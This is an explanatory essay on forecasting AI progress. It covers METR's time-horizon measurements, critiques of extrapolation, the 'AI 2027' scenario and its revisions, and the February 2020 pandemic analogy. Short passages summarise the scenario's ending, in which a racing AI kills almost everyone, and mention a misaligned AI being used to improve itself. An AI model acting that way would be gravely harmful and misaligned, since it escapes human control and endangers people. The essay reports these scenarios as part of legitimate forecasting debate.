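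The effect on forecasts depends on whether the gap is growing. A constant factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings, so at the current pace real work would follow the same curve about a year and a half behind the benchmark. An error in the starting count of an epidemic does fairly little harm for the same reason. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, METR's curve will be a poor guide to real work even after a correction for its level. Four months of data from one company are too few to settle this, but they are more direct evidence than another benchmark would be.

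### Measuring the longest tasks

Even for software, estimates of individual models' horizons are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best models could already do most of the tasks, so only the few longest ones distinguished between them. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set. The 27-hour figure comes from newer tasks, and Faisal notes that most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates.

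The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its level. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope will change little. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

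An error that affects only the longest tasks would be worse, because it would change the slope. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this possibility because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If the new tasks take half as long as METR thinks, the best horizon is 13.5 hours instead of 27, and it has doubled every 5.3 months since March 2025 instead of every 4.2. The doubling time would return to seven months only if METR had overestimated how long the new tasks take by nearly fourfold. An error that large is possible but would be surprising, so growth has probably sped up, though by an uncertain amount.

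A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the case for a single smooth trend since 2019, but it does not account for the recent growth, because the best models' horizons had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

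More broadly, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same improvement in capability, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Test scores can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. If Lewis is right, "AI capability is growing exponentially" has no clear meaning. METR's narrower claim does not depend on such a scale, because the horizon is measured in human working time and anyone can check whether it doubles. But a doubled horizon does not imply that a model is twice as intelligent or twice as useful.

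### What could keep the curve going

A simple model, which *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) takes from work by Sinha and colleagues, can explain why the horizon grows exponentially. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the AI has to get every step right, and it fails at each with probability ε. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n, which equals one half when n is about 0.69/ε, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. With a 1% error rate, the AI has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and with a 0.5% error rate, 138.

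Error rates typically fall as a power of the amount of computation used in training. If that amount grows exponentially, the error rate falls exponentially and the horizon rises exponentially. Under this model, observers can disagree about the size of the same progress because a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% looks small, but the resulting doubling of the horizon looks large.

The model is too simple to be the whole explanation. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter. Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes, which the model leaves out. Kwa and colleagues saw this ability improve. In samples of about 30 failed attempts per model, GPT-4 kept repeating failed actions in 12, and the later o1 did so in two.

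If this account is roughly right, the horizon depends on inputs that could run short. Exponential growth in computing power requires exponential growth in data centres and spending, or steadily better chips and algorithms. Developers may also run out of useful training data, though researchers have so far found new ways to generate it.

*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post written after METR enlarged its task set, gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It attributes the faster growth to companies' rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, which started as a small share of their computing budgets. Once that share is large, spending on reinforcement learning can no longer grow faster than the whole budget, so progress should return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The post put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues reported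 the same doubling time in November 2026, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, though the forecast extends to 2027.

AI's contribution to AI research could instead speed up progress. METR studied this inside Anthropic, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the findings. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's help with research was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR discloses this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and adds that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret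 the evidence.

Some forecasters go further and expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. METR gives a reason for this in its note on limitations. An AI that could do any intellectual task a person can would have an infinite horizon, and a curve with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite. But there is little data on how the doubling time will change. In one forecasting model, changing the assumption about this moves the arrival of an AI that can fully replace programmers from 2028 to 2050.

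### Alexander's answer to the S-curve objection

Scott Alexander's "The Sigmoids Won't Save You", published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to people who dismiss the curve because every exponential eventually levels off. Alexander accepts that this one will too, but objects to the assumption that it will do so soon. His main example is a team from the Wharton business school that fitted several types of curve to METR's data in early 2026 and projected a slowdown. The next AI model released beat their projection. One model is weak evidence when the error ranges are so wide, but growth had still not slowed by November.

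METR does not fit an S-curve to its data because nobody can estimate the ceiling reliably before growth slows, as in Cook's and Crozier's exercises. An exponential has fitted the time horizons better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. But a good fit to past data cannot rule out a bend next year.

Alexander thinks the best forecast comes from understanding what drives a trend. He asks critics either to present a model of those causes or to accept Lindy's law as the default. He dates the AI trend from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026. Under Lindy's law, he says, it has a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years.

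He also writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. Seven years is the median, since the rule gives the trend a 7/(7 + 7), or one-half, chance of lasting at least that long. The average is infinite, because the rule gives too much weight to extremely long trends. If we count every trend that lasts more than 100 further years as lasting exactly 100, the average is 19 years. With a cut-off of 1,000 years it is 35, and it keeps rising with the cut-off. The rule also gives a 9% chance of another 70 years, which would mean 120 doublings at one every seven months. Physical limits make that absurd, so the rule is only useful for fairly short periods.

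The result also depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander describes the rule as a forecast of how long a trend will last before it "changes shape", based on the time since it last did so. METR's curve apparently changed shape in 2024, when growth sped up. By that definition, the current trend was only about two years old when he wrote, so the rule gives it a 50% chance of ending within another two years. The seven-year figure makes sense for the claim that AI's horizon will keep growing exponentially at some rate, but it gives much less support to a forecast that assumes a doubling every 3.6 months.

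Alexander's demand on critics is reasonable when they claim to know that AI will never reach a certain level. It is less reasonable when they say only that the date is very uncertain, because his own rule implies the same. Lindy's law is also no answer to critics who accept the curve but doubt that METR's tasks represent real work.

### Extending trends or reasoning from causes

A forecaster can extend a curve without knowing why it has risen. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts suggest that this works fairly well for the costs of technologies that have been getting cheaper. But the method needs an existing record, and AI has none for many abilities. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already partly do. For tasks it cannot do, or does very badly, he prefers to reason from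 first principles, using quantities such as the brain's computing power and the amount of training data available.

Erdil's evidence is that people who extrapolated from existing AI systems often missed entirely new abilities. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do. It omitted programming, mathematics and answering questions, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years, and extrapolated that human-level AI was at least a century away. Erdil thinks most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks it cannot yet do, so he expects forecasters who rely on extrapolation alone to greatly underestimate it.

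Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of work and that automating 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work, would be worthwhile. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for better versions of existing language models, but not for AI that gains new abilities.

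Forecasts from first principles are much vaguer. Erdil estimates that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations by the age of 30, a total that the largest AI training runs had recently passed. Developers still lack learning methods as good as the brain's. To estimate when they might find them, he compares the computing AI research has used so far, at most about 10^30 operations, with an upper limit of 10^45 for what evolution could have used. He assumes that the amount required is equally likely to fall within any of the 15 orders of magnitude between these figures. If cumulative computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15, which gives a 20% chance of finding the methods by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then suggests that the true figure is higher because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

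That figure assumes that each factor of ten is equally likely, which no data support. Hans Moravec also compared computers with brains, but sufficient computing power did not produce intelligence as soon as he expected. Erdil avoids part of that mistake by treating the learning method as a separate problem, but he can only guess how hard it is. Forecasting from causes is safer when people can measure the cause, as with planned data centres, than when the cause is a method no one has discovered.

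METR's software curve is mostly the kind of trend Erdil recommends extrapolating, because AI can sometimes do its longest tasks. The seven-month trend underestimated progress because AI improved faster at a kind of work it could already partly do, which is not the reason Erdil stressed. For the next few doublings, the recent record is probably a better guide than any theory of intelligence, provided the forecast allows for both the slower and faster rates. Over several years, the supply of computing power and AI's contribution to research matter more, because either could change the rate.

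There is hardly any trend in research judgement to extrapolate. In a year, models went from clearly failing METR's design task to getting borderline results. That could be the start of rapid improvement, or judgement could prove much harder to train than coding because nobody can score it automatically.

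## The reception of the scenario "AI 2027"

METR's curve can be used to estimate when AI will complete longer software tasks, but not what would happen next. In April 2025, five writers published a detailed guess, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and surpasses people at every task within a year. Critics attacked its mathematics, and others thought the conclusion too extreme to take seriously. Events have since moved in much the same direction as the story, but mostly more slowly.

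The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In an earlier scenario, written in 2021, he anticipated $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project, and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

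### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026 its AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. By January 2027 a new model triples the pace, and in February China steals it. In March OpenBrain develops a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

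Even this workforce only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because coding is just one part of research. OpenBrain uses the workforce to train AI in the skills it still lacks, such as judging which experiments are worth running. By the end of the year, AI is better than every human at every task. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain slows down. In the other, it keeps racing against China, and the AI kills almost everyone.

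For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, the scenario depends instead on feedback, in which AI improves AI research and the improved AI speeds up research again. AI 2027 describes this as inherently much less predictable, and says the changes it places in 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower.

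Whether the feedback leads to runaway progress depends on two opposing effects. Better AI speeds up research, but researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Past trends are little help in predicting which effect will be stronger, because people did almost all the research. Progress may also have a ceiling. If a field would reach its limits after another five to ten years of human research, AI that worked 100 times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days. Feedback can therefore make an S-curve much steeper without raising its ceiling.

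The title misled some readers about the date. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later because they gave considerable weight to much later dates. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at launch that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. The authors added a clarification to the website in November 2025.

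A detailed story is also less likely to come true than a vague one. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 11%. Lifland accepted this in the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but thought specific hypotheses were worth working out even if each was unlikely. A wrong detail does not necessarily refute the main claim, since AI could automate research even if the scenario's theft by China never happened.

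### The critique of the timeline model

The authors supported the story with a statistical model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The most thorough criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The critique's strongest objection was to one of the curves used to extend METR's time horizon.

The curve starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second therefore takes about 4.1 months and the third 3.6. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the 10% reduction, the horizon after time t is

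H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only T₀/α, or 45 months. At that point the horizon becomes infinite, whatever its starting value.

Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of working time, about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. Those doublings would take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but only 37 months on the accelerating curve. Starting from a billionth of a second would add 40 doublings but only eight months on the accelerating curve. The date therefore depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on what AI can do now.

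titotal found little support for this shape. The authors had argued, for example, that companies were releasing new models sooner after finishing them. But if delays before release are shrinking, releases come closer together than the advances behind them, so the public record makes growth look faster than it was. The authors withdrew the argument. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the existing data, with dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

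Later data supported the model more than this criticism might suggest. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, the accelerating curve gives 2.4 hours for May 2026, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 1.9 hours, and METR's old seven-month doubling time gives 0.9 hours. All three were too low. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months would fit the two measurements just as well, so they do not show that growth will keep accelerating.

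*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) accepts part of the critique and reports payments of $500 each to titotal and another critic for finding mistakes. Fixing these, along with some smaller improvements, moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The response still defends the accelerating curve. It argues that long projects repeatedly draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should require less new ability than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

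The two sides also disagreed about how useful an unreliable model is. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models" and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The authors agreed about the plans but argued that the alternative to a model is unaided intuition. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, has to make some assumption about when AI will arrive, because ignoring it amounts to assuming it is far away. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply, also accepts the technical criticism but not titotal's conclusion about how people should act. Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit with past data.

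A 30% chance is large enough to affect a career decision, so the scenario was still relevant after the model was corrected. But titotal was right that readers could mistake the graphs for measurements, even though many of the numbers behind them were personal judgements.

### How the scenario has fared

Because the scenario contains many dated figures, its authors can calculate how fast events are moving compared with the story. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised this to between 70% and 90%. The table gives some individual results from both reviews.

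| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 (starting from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| China's lag behind the best American models in mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months on one index |
| China merges its AI research under state control | under way by mid-2026 | no sign by August 2026 |

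In 2026, revenue moved further ahead of the scenario, which projected that OpenBrain would earn $35 billion over the whole year. Todd reported that by July OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, so the larger company's must have been at least $50 billion. The authors consider their forecast of public attention their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They also think OpenAI and Anthropic are less secure than they had forecast.

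The authors were grading their own work, and the two overall figures are not fully comparable because the authors dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the August review, including the large miss on SWE-bench. The figures also depend on how the predictions are averaged. In February, weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% instead of 65%.

Most of these predictions also come from the part of the story that extended existing trends. The measure closest to the feedback process is how much AI speeds up AI research. By the authors' estimate, this had reached only 17% of the predicted level in February, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The overall score could therefore be good even if the step on which the second half of the story depends fails.

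### The update of November 2026

The authors have moved their dates both later and earlier. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's was still January 2030. Revising a forecast as evidence arrives is sensible, but changes of several years within a few months show how uncertain these dates are.

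The largest change came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

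The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. According to a Chinese news report, Ifeng's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase in speed. AI's contribution alone would then make progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

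The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, its estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would speed up progress by a factor of 1.08 to 2.5. The 80% share is METR's subjective guess and may also be wrong.

Several other methods gave similar dates. Extending the recent pace of progress gives a date in the second half of 2027, as does extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. But these methods rely largely on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent results would be. Employees may also exaggerate how much AI helps them. In an April survey, Anthropic staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as productive at coding, while a METR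 study of developers found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low, because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

The scenario's most important steps remain untested. No company has replaced its researchers with AI, and an AI that makes research 1.7 times as fast may still depend on people for the most important decisions. About a year of faster progress at one company also cannot show that the speed-up will keep growing, because a shortage of computing power or harder problems could stop it. Nobody has data on the scenario's later steps, in which superhuman AI researchers quickly produce superintelligence and superintelligence transforms the world soon afterwards.

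### Extraordinary claims

Many people reject the scenario on more general grounds. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, states the principle as "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." By this reasoning, the scenario deserves a low probability before anyone looks at the details, because it predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history and such events are rare.

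Bayes' rule shows how far this argument goes. It multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a claim a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99, then sees evidence that is 20 times more likely if the claim is true. The odds become 20 to 99, or a probability of 20/119, about 17%. The claim is still probably false, so doubt is justified, but few people would ignore a 17% chance of a catastrophe. A precaution that reliably prevented it would be worth taking if it cost less than about a sixth of the damage the catastrophe would cause.

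The same rule limits what enthusiasts can conclude. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 80%. But a new benchmark record and a new mathematical proof may both result from the same improvement in training, in which case the second adds much less. And if the prior were 0.1% instead of 1%, evidence 20 times more likely if the claim is true would raise the probability to only about 2%.

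The strength of the evidence for *AI 2027* also depends on which rival view the scenario is compared with. In 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results are strong evidence against the view that AI progress has stalled. They are much weaker evidence for *AI 2027* over the view that AI will keep improving quickly but change the world slowly, because impressive proofs are likely under both. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development distinguishes these two views better, which is why METR's uncertain estimate matters so much.

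### Sceptics who accept the direction

Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that capabilities are improving rapidly and that machines could in principle match any human ability. He acknowledges that forecasters who expected fast progress have often done better than their critics. But he thinks AI may improve itself more slowly than *AI 2027* predicts, become superhuman at some tasks but not others, and change society gradually.

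He does not think any argument for these doubts is decisive, so he wants governments and other institutions to take the possibility of superintelligence seriously. He also stresses that even the best sceptical arguments do not cast doubt on the direction of change. If AI takes over most intellectual work in 30 years instead of three, people will have more time to prepare but will face many of the same problems. His scepticism is therefore very different from a belief that AI is just hype.

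The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed a fuller alternative. In a 2025 essay they described AI as a "normal technology", one that may be as important as electricity but whose effects spread over decades while people and organisations adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient to AI's risks.

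This view has considerable historical support, including the continued demand for radiologists. The argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and schools, where new tools have to fit existing rules and habits. It is weaker for the feedback process in *AI 2027*, which takes place inside a company that can change its own methods quickly and has strong reasons to. The main obstacles there would be limited computing power and AI's weakness at open-ended research. The scenario includes such obstacles but assumes that OpenBrain overcomes them within months.

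AI could therefore automate research quickly and still take decades to change most workplaces. Evidence about how quickly hospitals or offices adopt AI would not settle how quickly companies such as Anthropic can improve their models, or vice versa. *AI 2027* is wrong if either process turns out to be slow.

### Why the warnings fail to register

Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, thinks people dismiss warnings about AI because the warnings describe the possible end of humanity in a calm, technical tone. The November update says that using a misaligned AI to improve itself would put humanity in "an extremely bad position". An Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, in what Wennerberg compares to the tone of a fun fact. Most people who believed this would be frantic, so listeners conclude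 that the speakers do not really believe it. Wennerberg himself assumes that the speakers are sincere, and does not judge whether their warnings are true.

This resembles the smoke-filled room, where students took other people's calm to mean there was no emergency. But people's tone is a poor guide to whether they are right. Doctors and epidemiologists also discuss deaths calmly, and frantic forecasters would give sceptics another reason to dismiss them. Wennerberg finds protesters from the group Stop AI more believable as people, but most of the public has not adopted their views either. Some forecasters are also not calm. When Kokotajlo shared the November forecast, he wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger, according to Ifeng.

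### Tests agreed in advance

People on both sides can explain away almost any outcome afterwards, so it helps if they decide beforehand what would change their minds. In 2025 Valentine, a writer on the forum LessWrong, proposed that people frightened by forecasts with short timelines should calm down and reconsider the reasoning that frightened them if life in 2028 still feels much as it did in 2025. Valentine worried that repeated alarms exhaust people and make them ignore later warnings. Many would also hear a 10% risk as either no risk or a certainty.

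Kokotajlo replied that he had honestly expected AI to arrive that soon, and at the time gave it a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Another reader, whose median forecast was 2030 to 2032, said an uneventful 2028 would not be reassuring. A fair test must therefore depend on what each person predicted. It also needs a clearer measure than how life feels, because AI could be automating research inside a few companies before most people notice any change.

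A programmer who doubts the scenario has also made dated predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not outperform most AI researchers or coders, and will not have taken many jobs outside a few fields. *AI 2027* predicts that by July 2027 AI will produce a video game of 2025 quality in a month, and the programmer predicts that it will not.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments prepare for several possible futures and agree on observable triggers for changing plans. If AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or does more than half of AI research, planners should stop assuming they have a long time. At the pace METR reported in November, the longest time horizon will reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, around May 2027, though the first trigger would probably require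 a success rate above 50%.

A missed date should change people's minds only in proportion to how confident the forecast was. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and another gives 2%. If it does not happen, an observer who had trusted both equally should now favour the second by about two to one, because the second had given that outcome 98% and the first 50%. That is far from a refutation of the first. *AI 2027* also assumes that companies will not deliberately slow down, although its authors are urging them to, so a miss would count for less if they did.

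## The comparison of AI with February 2020

Writers who expect rapid change from AI often compare the present with February 2020, when COVID-19 cases outside China were few but doubling every five or six days. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that many people in the technology industry make the same comparison. Its modest version holds that the lack of large effects today is only weak evidence about effects in later years, while its strong version holds that drastic change will arrive within weeks or months, as it did in March 2020.

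### From Schrittwieser to Shumer

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher who worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, made the comparison in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He wrote that politicians and journalists had treated the pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend made its scale obvious, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. He thought people who spoke of an AI "bubble" were making the same mistake. His evidence was METR's time-horizon curve and GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI's work with that of professionals in many occupations. He forecast that AI would be able to work alone for an eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of the year.

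On those two benchmarks, both forecasts came true early. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Slightly older models had already matched experts on GDPval, according to Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*. But a 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds only half the time on tasks of that length, which is less than most people would expect of a worker left alone for a day. Schrittwieser's account of 2020 also benefits from hindsight, since there were good reasons to doubt the curve in mid-February.

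In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the philosopher Will MacAskill used the pandemic to contrast two ways of forecasting. One is to assume that the fairly steady pace of technological change over the past century will continue, and the other is to study the underlying processes, which may reveal one growing so fast that the broader pattern cannot last. In early 2020, either the exponential growth in infections or normal daily life had to end.

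MacAskill used to favour the first approach, but since 2017 he has informally compared the two. He credits the second with better forecasts of COVID-19, its vaccines, solar power and AI. He wishes he had compared them more formally, and acknowledges that superforecasters do not share many of his views. Without a written record, it is hard to know whether he remembers the failures as well as the successes. He also argues that investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. This is a reason to expect unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years, but it also means investment cannot keep growing this fast afterwards.

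The blogger Bentham's Bulldog repeats MacAskill's analogy in *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* and draws the modest conclusion that nobody should be confident that AI will not become very capable just because it is not very capable yet. The blogger concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for COVID-19, but still calls an era of "ridiculously rapid growth" fairly likely, a claim the analogy alone cannot support.

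Some of the blog post's arithmetic also overstates growth. A quantity that doubles twice a year does grow a millionfold in a decade, but the post says AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, which works out to about 145,000-fold. The post also claims that progress would still be explosive if the trends slowed by a factor of five, but time horizons would then double every 35 months and grow only 11-fold in a decade.

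The most widely read version of this comparison is by Matt Shumer, the head of OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant. He posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X on 9 February 2026. Three days later, X's counter showed 73 million views, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), a copy of a New York Magazine interview. In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), a version adapted for Fortune, Shumer asks readers to remember February 2020 and how the world changed in about three weeks. He thinks AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19.

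Most of Shumer's evidence is personal. He describes an app to the AI, leaves his computer for four hours and returns to a finished product that the AI has tested itself. The managing partner of a large law firm told him that using AI was like having a team of associates available instantly. Shumer argues that programmers are the first to find that AI does their job better than they do, and that people in law, finance, medicine and other fields will soon have the same experience.

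The longer original also used METR's data. According to a summary by SeanZoR (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer extended the trend to AI that works independently for days within one year, for weeks within two, and on month-long projects within three. Progress would not have to speed up to meet these dates. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Doubling that every seven months gives 21 hours (nearly three working days) in February 2027, 70 hours (nearly two working weeks) in February 2028 and 229 hours (well over a working month) in February 2029.

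Shumer's claims about jobs went beyond what the curve showed. He wrote that the people building AI expected other professions to share the programmers' experience within one to five years, or less, according to some. Kahn quotes him as adding in the original, "I think 'less' is more likely." The Fortune version replaces this with a vaguer prediction of more disruption soon. In both versions, Shumer wrote that AI could be capable of causing massive disruption by the end of 2026, and in the Fortune version he added that the effects would take some time to spread through the economy. In the interview, he said that AI might not affect people within a year. His opening, in which everything changes in three weeks, therefore suggests much faster change than most of his forecasts.

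### Doubts about Shumer's evidence and record

Many critics objected that Shumer relied on anecdotes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype". In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus pointed out that Shumer gave no data showing that AI can write whole complex apps without errors, and did not mention that METR's figures refer to a 50% success rate and to coding, not work in general. Marcus also relied partly on an anecdote, from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found her AI coding assistant sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening, as when it replaced correct recordings of English sounds with subtly wrong ones. Both accounts can be true, since a few impressive successes do not show how often a system fails. Marcus agreed with Shumer that people can leave the newest systems to work alone more than before.

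Others pointed to Shumer's business interest. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes the editor Jeffrey Bilbro, who dismissed the essay as the work of "someone with a vested interest in spreading AI hype". Shumer does run an AI company, and he invites readers to follow him on X for advice on which models to use.

He has also made at least one wrong claim about AI. On 5 September 2024 he announced Reflection 70B, a language model that he called "the world's top open-source model". Outside researchers could not reproduce its benchmark results. Five days later he apologised and said he had got ahead of himself, according to Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*.

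VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) reports that Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, later found a bug that had inflated some scores. Shumer was a small investor in the company. The model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, while its score on MMLU rose slightly. Some users suspected that the service was secretly passing their requests to Anthropic's Claude. Chaudhary denied this and said that Shumer had no access to the code or servers. Sceptics replied that Chaudhary had had a month and could have trained a new model in that time to support his account. Shumer therefore published incorrect results, but the accusation of fraud remains unproven.

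This is a good reason to discount Shumer's reports about his own work, which nobody else can check, but not to discount METR's measurements or Schrittwieser's and MacAskill's versions of the comparison.

### How AI differs from a virus

The table compares the main features of the two cases.

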